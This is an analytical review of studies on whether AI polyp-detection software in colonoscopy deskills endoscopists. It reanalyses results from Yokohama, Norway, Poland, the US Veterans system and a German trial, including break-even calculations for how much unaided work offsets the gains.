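Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, accept that deskilling may be less of an issue with continuous exposure, "at least in a Japanese context". However, endoscopists in the Yokohama rooms without AI had higher detection rates for adenomas of 6 mm and over, adenomas with high-grade dysplasia (the cell changes closest to cancer) and invasive cancers. Henry and East suggest that CADe distracts endoscopists by drawing them to trivial growths of 1–5 mm at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, unaided detection held up in Yokohama and detection with AI suffered.

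In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers confirm the difference and give the counts:

| Lesion | With CADe | Without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) |

The printed percentages make the difference in high-grade adenomas look larger than it is. Each group had 2,356 patients, so 79 high-grade adenomas would be 3.4% and 72 would be 3.1%, which is almost no difference. The printed figures don't match these, so they can't be shares of patients. They fit if the team divided by all the lesions found, roughly 1,700 without CADe and 2,400 with it. CADe finds extra small polyps, which lowers the percentage of lesions that are serious even if the endoscopist finds just as many serious ones.

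The 47 cancers were split 31 to 16 between the two groups. If each cancer were equally likely to turn up in either group, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 25. That suggests a real difference, but it is weaker evidence than the probability of one in 1,000 that Henry and East quote. The share of patients with an advanced growth was similar, at 4.7% without CADe and 4.1% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

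The Japanese team point out that these lesions were large, with the cancers averaging 20.6 mm across and the high-grade adenomas 10.3 mm, whereas CADe mainly helps endoscopists find small, subtle growths. They therefore think it more likely that the patients differed in some way that the matching missed. This is a reasonable explanation for the cancers, but it weakens the team's own conclusion. If sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching, they may also have had more adenomas to find, which could have kept unaided ADR high even if the endoscopists' skill had declined.

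In their reply, the team also suggest that the endoscopists did well without AI because they had learned from using it. This is possible, but the team concede that they cannot easily separate the two effects, since the same people did both kinds of examination throughout. They call for cautious interpretation and larger, longer studies.

### Taking the software away in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues tested whether endoscopists learn from CADe, expecting it to raise detection and the gain to last after they removed it. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists at a university clinic, a local hospital and a busy outpatient practice performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without CADe, then with Medtronic's GI Genius, then without it again. Seven of the endoscopists were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000.

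The table gives PDR-5 in each phase. The last two rows divide the inexperienced group by how many colonoscopies they did after removal.

| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 304/1,075 (28.3%) | 291/1,088 (26.7%) | 284/1,045 (27.2%) |
| Inexperienced (7) | 216/678 (31.9%) | 257/651 (39.5%) | 173/476 (36.3%) |
| Inexperienced, 82 or more after removal (4) | 142/379 (37.5%) | 178/400 (44.5%) | 163/420 (38.8%) |
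| Inexperienced, 25 or fewer after removal (3) | 74/299 (24.7%) | 79/251 (31.5%) | 10/56 (17.9%) |

The experienced endoscopists' detection hardly changed. Their odds ratio relative to the first phase was 0.92 with CADe and 0.93 after its removal, and both intervals ran from 0.76 to 1.12. Slightly fewer of their patients in the last phase were under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer. Such patients tend to have more polyps, so this may account for part of the small decrease.

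This result is reassuring about experienced doctors like these, but it is a weak test of what happens to doctors who rely on the software. CADe did not raise these doctors' detection even while it was running, so they may never have come to rely on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced endoscopists may be less enthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance, and so use it less effectively. Doctors who pay little attention to the boxes CADe draws would lose little when it is withdrawn.

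With CADe, the inexperienced endoscopists' PDR-5 rose by 7.6 percentage points (odds ratio adjusted for differences between patients 1.43, interval 1.11 to 1.84). After the software was withdrawn, their PDR-5 was 36.3%, so they appear to have kept more than half of the gain.

The seven endoscopists probably did not improve. Three of them performed only 17, 25 and 14 colonoscopies in the last phase, well short of the planned 100, and these three had the lowest PDR-5 at the start. They did 44% of the group's colonoscopies in the first phase and 12% in the last, so the group average rose because its weakest detectors counted for less. Weighting each endoscopist's last-phase rate by their share of first-phase colonoscopies gives a group PDR-5 of about 30% after the AI was removed, slightly below where it began, with a margin of error of nearly seven points either way.

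Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model accounts for this by giving each endoscopist an individual baseline. The odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 1.03, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.34. Detection fell back to roughly its old level when the software was withdrawn, and the team did not find the lasting improvement they had hoped for.

That odds ratio does not adjust for changes in the patients. Pedersen and colleagues included a factor in their adjusted analysis only if it showed some sign of an effect by itself, and the phase did not. The median age of the inexperienced group's patients rose from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 25.8% to 15.1%. In this group, each five years of age multiplied the odds of detection by about 1.2, and inflammatory bowel disease reduced them by about a third even after adjustment. The later patients should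 therefore have had more polyps to find. Adjusting for these changes would probably bring the odds ratio below 1, though the published totals do not show by how much.

The results for individuals point in no clear direction. Among the inexperienced endoscopists, PDR-5 fell for three between the first and last phases, stayed the same for two and rose for two. Among the experienced, it fell for three and rose for three. Pedersen and colleagues describe these endoscopists as "deskilled" or "upskilled", but this overinterprets the numbers. All 13 results are within the range of chance, even one experienced endoscopist's rise from 14.3% to 27.7% and another's fall from 36.1% to 28.5%. With about 100 colonoscopies in each phase and a PDR-5 near 30%, an individual's rate would have to change by about 13 points to stand out from chance.

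PDR-5 could also miss a loss of skill because it excludes polyps under 5 mm, which make up much of what CADe adds to detection. An endoscopist who had become worse at spotting the smallest polyps would have the same PDR-5 as before. Pedersen and colleagues argue that larger polyps are more relevant, which is fair when assessing harm to patients but less helpful when assessing whether endoscopists have become worse at detecting polyps.

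### What the Norwegian trainees would have done anyway

Improvement through ordinary practice is a more serious problem for the Norwegian study than for the Yokohama one, because half of the Norwegian endoscopists were still early in their careers. For the inexperienced group, the average colonoscopy in the last phase took place about 17 months after the average one in the first. If ordinary practice would have raised their PDR-5 from 32% to 36% in that time, ending at 32% would mean that they had lost, or failed to gain, four percentage points.

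Pedersen and colleagues tested for this by including in their model the time since each endoscopist's first colonoscopy in the study, in three-month steps. Time had no significant effect on PDR-5 in either group. This result is less informative than it might be because every endoscopist went through the phases in the same order. Later colonoscopies were nearly always in later phases, so the effects of time and phase are hard to separate.

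Other research on trainees helps estimate how much improvement to expect. Pedersen and colleagues cite Schult and colleagues, who found that trainees' ADR stayed the same after their first 300 colonoscopies. They also cite Gianotti and colleagues, who found that ADR rose after more than 140 supervised procedures and estimated that trainees needed 325 to reach an adequate ADR in male patients and 539 in female patients. The Norwegian endoscopists had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies when they joined. Some were probably past the steep part of the learning curve and others were still on it, so the hidden improvement may be small but is unlikely to be zero.

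Pedersen and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against CADe exposure eroding skill, at least among less experienced endoscopists. The most direct support comes from the four endoscopists who did enough colonoscopies in every phase. Their PDR-5 was 37.5% before CADe and 38.8% after it was removed, which makes a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely, even if they would have improved somewhat anyway. The other three fell from 24.7% to 17.9%. That would be worrying in a larger sample, but the later figure rests on only ten detections in 56 colonoscopies, so chance could easily explain the fall. These three had also done very few colonoscopies since CADe was removed, so any real decline could reflect lack of practice rather than reliance on AI.

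### Endoscopists who learned with AI

The endoscopists in the Yokohama and Norwegian studies could already perform colonoscopies unaided before they first used the software. Orzeszko and colleagues studied doctors who had the software while they were learning. Their study therefore bears on never-skilling, and it is the only one of the three that compares people who used AI with people who did not.

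At one Polish centre, three doctors trained without AI and three trained with ENDO-AID, the system that the four centres in the Polish deskilling study used. Each doctor had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then looked back at each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI.

The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of their patients and sessile lesions in 12.5%, compared with 30.3% and 7.1% for the other doctors. The AI-trained group also took about a minute longer to withdraw the scope, although this time was missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues propose that training with AI made the doctors look more closely even once it was gone, rather than leaving them dependent on it, though they add that this may not apply to experts. CADe puts boxes around many things that are not polyps, and a trainee who has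 to check each one may get into the habit of examining the bowel closely.

The comparison accounts for natural improvement because the doctors in both groups were at the same career stage. All had finished training and were doing their first 1,000 colonoscopies on their own. The patients were also alike, with a median age of 64 in both groups and a similar mix of reasons for the examination.

The study's weakness is that it has only three doctors in each group. The published interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, comes from treating the 6,000 colonoscopies as independent. That would be right for comparing these particular doctors, but the question is whether AI training makes doctors in general find more, and more patients per doctor can't make up for having so few doctors.

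Doctors differ a great deal without any help from AI. Orzeszko and colleagues themselves cite trainee ADRs that ranged from 14% to 36% in one study and from 17% to 31% in another. Suppose the true ADRs of newly trained endoscopists have a standard deviation of five points, which is modest for such ranges. The difference between the averages of two groups of three then has a standard error of

√(5²/3 + 5²/3) = 4.1 points

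A gap of 5.3 points or more would turn up about one time in five even if AI training made no difference at all.

The same point holds without any assumption about the spread. Six doctors can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed the other three, a split that clean would occur by chance one time in 20, or one time in ten if the opposite result would have been equally newsworthy. A two-sided test therefore can't reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, however the six doctors rank.

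AI may also not have been the only difference in training. The doctors learned from several mentors, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite evidence that trainees find more adenomas when their mentors are good at detecting them. One outstanding teacher in the AI group, or one unusually careful trainee, could have produced most of the gap. The researchers had no ADRs from the training period, which might have shown whether the groups already differed. They call for randomised trials, which would need many more trainees rather than many more patients.

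The three doctors who learned with CADe averaged an ADR of 35.5% over 3,000 unaided colonoscopies, which would be unlikely if learning with CADe routinely left doctors unable to find polyps without it. Severe never-skilling therefore looks improbable in a programme like this one, with at least 500 supervised procedures. The result is much weaker evidence that AI makes trainees better.

### Radiology residents with AI support

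*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) is sometimes grouped with these studies because of its title. The researchers tested eight radiology residents at a large hospital in Brescia, Italy, four in their first year and four in their third. The residents rated how badly COVID-19 had affected the lungs on chest X-rays by scoring each of six lung zones from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 18. The researchers compared these totals with a consensus of five radiologists.

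Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available on request, and 50 with the AI's scores always shown. When AI was optional, they requested it in 70% of cases. Their errors were smaller with AI, and they agreed with each other more. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.665 without AI, 0.788 with AI on request and 0.813 with AI always shown.

These figures measure how well residents perform with AI. Savardi and colleagues did not test them again without it, so the improvement may have ended when the AI was withdrawn, as it did for the inexperienced endoscopists in Norway. A single round of reading also leaves little time for skill to improve or decline.

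The researchers looked at what happened when the AI was wrong and describe the residents as resilient to deskilling, but they observed something closer to automation bias, or resistance to it. The five experts had agreed that an error of up to two points in the total score was acceptable. When the AI was off by between two and three points, the residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. When it was off by more than three, they stopped following it, and the first-year residents' errors even shrank as the AI's grew. The residents seem to have noticed large errors but not moderate ones.

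When the AI made its worst mistakes, the residents' scores were off by an average of 2.88 points with AI on request and 2.75 with AI always shown, more than the experts considered acceptable. The AI's suggestions may have misled the residents, or these X-rays may have been hard to score. The study cannot show which, because each set of 50 images was used in only one condition, so no resident scored the same images without AI.

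## The case that results with AI matter more than skill without it

Some clinicians accept that AI may weaken unaided detection but doubt that it matters much. If the software is nearly always on and endoscopists find more with it, their ability to work without it matters only on the rare occasions when it is off. Doctors have let old skills go before, once a better tool was reliably available. Wachter's example was the stethoscope. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, gave a closer example at a conference that Tanner (2026) covered in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* He used to worry about how younger colleagues trained in laparoscopic and robotic surgery, which is done through small cuts with a camera, would fix a complication. "They don't know how to open the abdomen," he recalled thinking. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons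 can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

Jason Dominitz, who directs the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) gastroenterology programme, compares CADe to a car's back-up camera in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. He asks whether drivers who depend on the camera have more accidents without it, and then what follows if having the camera prevents accidents.

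In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) compare AI to the calculator, which they say freed mathematicians for harder problems. They argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when a machine performs a task entirely by itself, and that doctors will then move on to supervising AI, complex procedures and the human side of care. But in colonoscopy, losing skill seems to matter more now, while the software does only part of the search and some rooms don't have it. If software could reliably do the whole search, patients would lose little when endoscopists forgot how.

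Speaking at the same conference, Eric Poon of Duke Health was less relaxed than Chehade. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he said, and he asked which skills doctors need to retain.

### Where the surgical comparison holds

Gallbladder removal is a good test of Chehade's example, because surgeons have done it laparoscopically for more than 30 years. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky, 2025), a review of 100 articles, supports much of what he says. When inflammation makes the normal operation too dangerous, a surgeon can now work through small cuts to remove most of the gallbladder and leave the risky part, or to drain it and return weeks later. A third option is to suck out the gallbladder's contents without leaving a drain. In one surgeon's series that used this method, 5 of 757 patients needed open surgery, compared with 55 of 1,209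 in other operations from the same period. Switching to open surgery also doesn't make a difficult gallbladder easy to remove.

But surgeons still need open surgery skills for when they cannot control bleeding or suspect they have injured the bile duct. In *Intra-operative gallbladder scoring predicts conversion of laparoscopic to open cholecystectomy*, which covered 504 patients in 16 countries, surgeons switched to open surgery in 7.5% of planned operations and 22.4% of emergencies. Abdallah and colleagues say that trainees can no longer acquire these skills in residency programmes. They advise young surgeons to call a more experienced colleague, but this will work only until those colleagues retire.

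Surgeons can also lose practice in a technique faster than the need for it declines. *Is thoracotomy in danger of becoming a lost skill?*, by Jones, Buller and colleagues, examined lung operations at a hospital in Leeds. Between 2017 and 2021, six trainees averaged 2.6 open-chest operations a year each, whereas one trainee in the preceding five years had averaged 25.6. Yet 22.3% of the hospital's planned lung resections were still open. *Assessment of Surgeon Performance of Advanced Open Surgical Skills* describes the same problem in American training and concludes that educators must now teach open technique deliberately. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* reports a similar fear among some surgeons that training on robots will erode laparoscopic skills.

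The comparison with surgery is weaker for colonoscopy. A surgeon can remove a gallbladder through small cuts without ever having done the open operation, but an endoscopist using CADe still needs unaided skill to catch the software's errors, as Ahmad argued. A surgeon who cannot stop a bleed also knows to send for help, whereas an endoscopist who misses an adenoma doesn't, because the bowel looks normal.

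Laparoscopy also has better evidence that patients benefit than CADe, for which the evidence is mostly about detection. Abdallah and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of ten trials in patients with inflamed gallbladders, in which the odds of complications were about half as high with laparoscopy as with open surgery.

### How much CADe adds

In trials, the gain in adenoma detection rate (ADR) varies by product. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients and found that ENDO-AID multiplied ADR by 1.26 and GI Genius by 1.15. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled seven trials and found a ratio of 1.12 for GI Genius. Its ratio for advanced adenomas was 1.01, with an interval of 0.90 to 1.13, so those trials don't show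 that the software finds more of the most dangerous growths.

A hospital deciding whether to buy computer-aided detection (CADe) needs to know what happens to all its patients afterwards. The best evidence comes from *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), which covers about 334,000 colonoscopies. The VA equipped 42 facilities with GI Genius, a CADe device, between October 2022 and February 2023. Another 97 facilities served as controls, and the researchers assigned each a random start date so that it also had before and after periods to compare.

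| Facilities | ADR before | ADR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 with CADe | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
| 97 without | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |

The equipped facilities therefore gained 4.9 points relative to the others. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 22% higher with CADe available (interval 15% to 28%). The objection that AI exposure lowers ADR in the control arms of trials largely does not apply here, because the control endoscopists worked at facilities without the devices.

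Endoscopists improved by similar amounts whatever their starting ADR, even those who began above 65%. This is evidence against Siddique's view that the best endoscopists gain least. Among those who started below 40%, 55% at AI-equipped facilities reached 40%, compared with 20% at control facilities. Detection of cancers and sessile serrated lesions did not improve, and the researchers had no data on polyp size or advanced adenomas.

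Accounts differ on how the VA chose the facilities. Dominitz and colleagues describe the selection as random, and the trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, excludes facilities that received devices in any other way. In a conference talk, however, Dominitz (2025) said the VA focused on facilities with low ADRs. Some of those would have improved anyway through regression to the mean. But the equipped facilities began only 1.1 points below the controls, so regression could explain about one of the 4.9 points.

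### Whether the Veterans study counted unaided colonoscopies

The registration, as MedPath reproduces it, covers any colonoscopy at a VA medical centre and compares facilities, so a colonoscopy at an equipped facility counted whether or not the endoscopist used the device. In a survey of 124 endoscopists at these facilities, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, so some examinations were unaided. If AI use made endoscopists worse at those, the 4.9-point difference already includes that effect.

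This is the strongest evidence for the view that results with AI matter more. It does not show that there was no damage, because the study had no record of which colonoscopies used CADe. Let *g* be the gain in ADR when AI is on, *l* the loss when it is off, both measured against ADR before AI, and *s* the share of colonoscopies done without it. Then

net change = (1 − *s*)*g* − *sl*

Suppose endoscopists at the equipped facilities did a fifth of their colonoscopies unaided. If they lost no skill, a net change of 4.9 points means that AI added 4.9/0.8, or 6.1 points, when it was on. If they lost six points when it was off, as endoscopists in Poland did, AI must have added (4.9 + 0.2 × 6.0)/0.8, or 7.6 points. From a starting ADR of about 51%, the two pooled estimates for GI Genius give almost exactly these gains, 6.1 points for the ratio of 1.12 and 7.6 for the ratio of 1.15. The Veterans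 result therefore fits both no deskilling and as much deskilling as the Polish study found.

The first results covered about six months. In the second six months, ADR at the equipped facilities declined slightly, which Dominitz said might be because endoscopists used the devices less. Less use would lower ADR even if no endoscopists had lost skill, but would lower it more if they had. If the unaided share rose from 20% to 30%, the net gain would fall by 0.6 points in the first scenario above and by 1.4 points in the second. Dominitz reports that the VA's endoscopy reporting software now tracks CADe use, so the VA could distinguish between the two scenarios in future.

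The VA has since bought about 400 devices, enough for every colonoscopy room. This makes unaided colonoscopies rarer, but it also leaves no facilities without the devices to serve as controls. An editorial published with the study warned that CADe could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the device is taken away (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). A facility-wide ADR would not reveal that problem while the devices were on.

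### The German trial that found no clear gain

*Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* is the main study to weigh against the Veterans study. Ten endoscopists at five German practices, who had each performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies, examined 914 patients. The software, EndoMind, ran in every examination but displayed its detection boxes in a random half. ADR was 34.5% with the boxes and 32.9% without, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (confidence interval −4.5 to 7.7).

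That interval includes the 4.9 points from the Veterans study, so the two results don't conflict. The German team had planned for a gain of nine points, in line with the early trials. With about 457 patients in each group, a real gain of 4.9 points would have produced a statistically significant result only about one time in three. The team estimated that a trial would need more than 6,000 patients per group to settle the question.

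The kind of adenoma the endoscopists found is a bigger problem for the case for CADe. Adenomas under 6 mm made up 73.9% of those found with the boxes and 61.4% of those found without. The endoscopists found 29 advanced adenomas with the boxes and 41 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested AI on 1,356 people in Taiwan. Detection rose significantly only among those with a positive stool test, and the gain came mainly from the tiniest adenomas. The extra finds also meant more frequent follow-up colonoscopies. If most of the extra adenomas found with CADe are small, the rise in ADR may prevent fewer cancers than an equal rise from more careful searching.

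### Why the interval-cancer analysis cannot settle it

The best defence of CADe would be evidence that fewer patients develop cancer after a colonoscopy. Muhammad Ali Butt of the University of Minnesota and colleagues presented what looks like such evidence in May 2026. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection*, they used American health records to match more than 1.5 million patients who had colonoscopies in 2015–2019 with the same number from 2022–2025. Between 6 and 36 months after the examination, 0.21% of the earlier patients and 0.11% of the later ones were diagnosed with colorectal cancer (CRC). HMP Global's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) quotes the team's conclusion that AI use was associated with "nearly 50% lower interval CRC".

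However, Butt and colleagues compared calendar periods, not colonoscopies with and without AI. Many endoscopists in the later period did not have the software. Butt calls the result "a temporal association, and not causation", and acknowledges that quality programmes, awareness of ADR targets and follow-up guidelines were also changing.

The figures give other reasons for caution. The records show adenomas in 1.8% of the earlier patients and 3.6% of the later ones, but a competent endoscopist finds them in at least a quarter of patients. Most adenomas are evidently missing from the data, so the doubling could be due to better record-keeping. Anyone examined after May 2023 had less than 36 months of follow-up by the conference. Unless the analysis allowed for this, the later group would have fewer cancers simply because less time had passed.

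The fall is also too large for CADe alone to explain. Corley and colleagues found a 3% lower risk of interval cancer for each extra point of ADR. At that rate, a gain of 4.9 points would lower the risk by about 14% (0.97^4.9 = 0.86). A 47% fall would require a gain of about 21 points, far more than trials of CADe have found. A large European trial now under way, which randomises whole groups, should give better evidence on cancer and deaths.

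### How much unaided work tips the balance

Whether a department gains or loses overall depends on how often its endoscopists work without AI. The formula above gives the break-even point. The net change is positive as long as

*s* < *g*/(*g* + *l*)

With the Veterans gain of 4.9 points and the Polish loss of 6.0, the department's ADR rises overall as long as endoscopists do less than 4.9/10.9, or about 45%, of colonoscopies unaided. If they do 10% unaided, ADR rises by 3.8 points. If they do half unaided, it falls by about half a point. The 4.9 points is a cautious estimate of the gain with AI on, because it averages in some unaided examinations. With the 7.6-point gain from the earlier example, the limit would be 56%.

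The limit moves a good deal with other plausible figures:

| Gain with AI on | Loss with AI off | AI helps overall if the unaided share is below |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 (Veterans study) | 1.6 (smallest loss in the Polish interval) | 75% |
| 4.9 (Veterans study) | 6.0 (Polish estimate) | 45% |
| 4.9 (Veterans study) | 10.5 (largest loss in the Polish interval) | 32% |
| 1.6 (German trial) | 6.0 (Polish estimate) | 21% |

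If a department has the software in every room, the only unaided examinations are those during a breakdown, so their share is well below all of these limits. The case that results with AI matter more is strongest there. In a department that equips half its rooms, as Yokohama did, the share is above most of the limits. The calculation assumes that the loss is the same regardless of how much endoscopists use AI, though those who rarely use it presumably lose less.

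It also treats every point of ADR as equally valuable. ADR rose from about 51% to 55% in the Veterans study and fell from 28% to 22% in the Polish one. Pilonis and colleagues found no visible benefit from improvement above 26%, so a point lost in Poland may lead to more cancers than a point gained at the VA prevents. That would bring the limit below 45%. Even when the total is positive, the patients examined without AI are worse off than if the department had never bought it.

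A more basic problem is that the gain and the loss were measured in different places and may not occur together. A department that gained 4.9 points with AI on and lost 6.0 with it off would have a gap of 10.9 points between its aided and unaided examinations. The actual gap was 8.1 points in Yokohama and 2.9 in Poland, where even the top of the interval was only about 7.5.

The Polish figures by themselves give a much worse answer. ADR with AI on was 3.1 points lower than before AI, so *g* is −3.1 and

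net change = −3.1(1 − *s*) − 6.0*s* = −3.1 − 2.9*s*

The adenoma detection rate would fall by 3.1 percentage points if endoscopists used AI in every colonoscopy, and by more if they sometimes worked without it. In the months after installation, they did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without AI, and the detection rate across all 1,382 was 24.0%, 4.5 points lower than before installation.

The 3.1-point fall with AI on is uncertain (the interval runs from a fall of about 7.5 points to a rise of about 1.4), and it may have nothing to do with AI. If something else lowered detection at the Polish centres that winter, the falls with and without AI both need correcting by the same amount, which makes the gain from AI larger and the loss of skill smaller. For AI to have added 4.9 points in Poland, that other cause would have to have lowered detection by 8.0 points. That is more than the whole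 drop in unaided detection, so there would be no deskilling to weigh against the gain.

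## Whether AI caused the Polish decline

Other things besides AI changed at the four Polish centres between autumn 2021 and the following winter. Budzyń and colleagues name most of the rival explanations and answer some of them. Sánchez adds seasonal variation, which data from one autumn and one winter cannot rule out.

### Different patients

The reason for the colonoscopy is unknown for 537 of the 1,443 unaided patients (37.2%). That share rose from 35.1% before AI to 39.8% after. If the later patients in this group had fewer adenomas than the earlier ones, ADR would have fallen without any change in skill.

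Budzyń and colleagues reply that the fall remained after they adjusted for differences between the patients, but the adjustment was coarse. Their model splits age into two groups at 60 and reasons for the examination into alarm symptoms and everything else, so patients under surveillance for earlier polyps share a category with patients whose reason is unknown. In the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues, endoscopists working without CADe found a polyp of 5 mm or more in 55% of surveillance patients, compared with 28% of patients with symptoms.

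Age also matters, because in the same Norwegian data each extra five years raised the odds of a detection by about 17%. The median age in Poland fell by three years. If every patient had been three years younger, ADR would have dropped by about two percentage points, and splitting patients at age 60 would account for only part of that drop. The real effect was probably smaller, since a quarter of the patients were 70 or older in both periods.

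The recorded reasons for colonoscopy do not explain the fall. Surveillance patients rose from 15.0% of the total to 17.1%, which should have raised ADR slightly. ADR also fell within every group, by 4.2 points among patients with reasons such as a change in bowel habits and by 20.8 points among the 32 with a positive stool test. A shift of patients between groups would not lower ADR within each group. For a change in patients to explain the fall, the people within the groups would also have to have changed, most likely in the large group with unknown reasons.

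ADR fell by 6.7 points among women under 60, by 8.1 among older women and by 8.0 among men under 60, but it rose by 1.6 points among men of 60 and over. A general loss of skill should have affected these older men too, but the interval for their change includes a fall of almost ten points, so they may not be a real exception. (The article prints this interval as −9.8 to 3.0, but an interval centred on 1.6 would end at 13.0.)

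A hidden change in the mix of patients would have to be very large to explain the whole decline. Suppose that endoscopists are twice as likely to find an adenoma in some patients as in the rest, and that these patients made up half the total in autumn. Their share would have to drop to about 18% in winter to take ADR from 28.4% to 22.4%. A change that large would probably have been visible in the patients' ages or recorded reasons for colonoscopy. A smaller change could still explain one or two percentage points of the decline.

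The work did not shift towards weaker endoscopists. The three surgeons had a lower ADR than the physicians in both periods, but their share of the unaided examinations fell from 16% before AI to 11% after.

### The suspended screening programme

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme from 1 January 2022 until December. The four centres used the spare capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues call this a potential confounder but offer no specific answer to it.

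Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre that the extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time. But the figures do not show that the endoscopists were busier. They cover only diagnostic examinations, and in autumn the centres were also doing screening examinations. If diagnostic patients took the places of screening patients, the endoscopists were about as busy as before. The total number of colonoscopies each endoscopist did per day would show whether their workload rose, but the article does not give it.

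The suspension may also have changed which patients the centres saw. Clinics usually examine urgent cases first, so the patients left in a backlog may be less likely to have anything wrong. But in these data, the most urgent cases, patients with alarm symptoms, had a lower ADR than the others (20.3% versus 26.5%), and their share of all patients hardly changed (12.5% before and 12.0% after). The waiting-list patients may still have differed in ways that the endoscopy reports do not record.

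The effect of AI is hard to separate from that of the suspension of screening because the software arrived only weeks before the suspension. In autumn, a centre did about 16 diagnostic colonoscopies a week, so the 100 run-in colonoscopies that the team excluded at each centre would have taken about six weeks, into January, or less if screening examinations counted towards them. Most of the later unaided examinations therefore probably took place after screening had stopped. The suspension also affected all four centres at once, so the fall at all four is weaker evidence that AI was the cause.

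### Withdrawal times, high starting rates and missing controls

Zhou stresses that withdrawal times are missing. Endoscopists who were fitting more patients into a day may have withdrawn the scope faster and seen less. But AI could also have led to faster withdrawals, because endoscopists who had come to trust the software might hurry even on days without it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need withdrawal times together with the number of patients on each day's list, since workload would not easily explain fast withdrawals on quiet days.

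The team accept that regression to the mean may explain why the centres with the highest initial detection rates fell furthest, but it is a poor explanation for the overall decline. The centres were in the study because they had joined ACCEPT, and there is no sign that anyone chose them for having high initial rates.

Regression to the mean should have been small even for the highest centre. With about 199 examinations per centre, each starting ADR has a standard error of 3.2 points from chance, or a variance of about 10. The variance of the four starting rates is 68, so chance accounts for roughly 15% of the spread, and each centre should move about 15% of the way back towards the average. Centre 3 started 11.3 points above the average, so it should have fallen by 1.7 points, but it fell by 12.1. This estimate is rough because it uses only four centres and ignores any real variation between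 seasons. Data from the previous year would give a better estimate.

The lack of control centres is a more serious problem. Clinics without AI would have gone through the same winter and suspension. The Veterans study included 97 facilities without the devices, where detection fell by 0.7 points anyway. Researchers could still try a similar comparison in Poland, using the records of clinics that had no AI in early 2022.

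Budzyń and colleagues had no control group, so they rely on the short time frame and the endoscopists' long experience. This reasonably addresses natural drift in skill, but not changes in patients or workload. It also makes their own explanation harder to believe. Osmani asked whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had only changed their habits.

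### Lower detection even with the software on

After AI was introduced, ADR across all examinations, with and without AI, was 24.0% (331/1,382), down from 28.4%. The interval for the difference runs from −8.3 to −0.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The unaided examinations account for part of the fall, but ADR was also lower in examinations with AI, at 25.3%.

This is hard to explain by the simplest account of deskilling, in which endoscopists get used to the AI's boxes and search badly without them. They still had the boxes on days with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same software raised ADR by a relative 20% or so. The same increase would take the autumn rate from 28.4% to about 34.1%.

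The table takes the unaided fall to 22.4% as given and shows what ADR with AI on should then have been under different explanations.

| Explanation | Expected ADR with AI on |
|---|---|
| Endoscopists search worse only when AI is off, and AI adds 20% | 34.1% |
| Endoscopists search worse only when AI is off, and AI adds nothing for experts | 28.4% |
| Endoscopists search worse whether AI is on or off, and AI adds 20% | 26.9% |
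| Patients or workload lowered detection, and AI adds 20% | 26.9% |
| Observed (95% interval) | 25.3% (22.2% to 28.5%) |

The first explanation clearly fails. The second barely fits, but it is plausible, because CADe did not help the experienced endoscopists in Norway and made no clear difference for those in the German trial. Under this explanation, the 3.1-point fall with AI on would be due to chance or to something else that happened that winter. If something else lowered detection by 3.1 points whether AI was on or off, only the remaining 2.9 points of the unaided fall could be due to deskilling, and chance could easily account for those.

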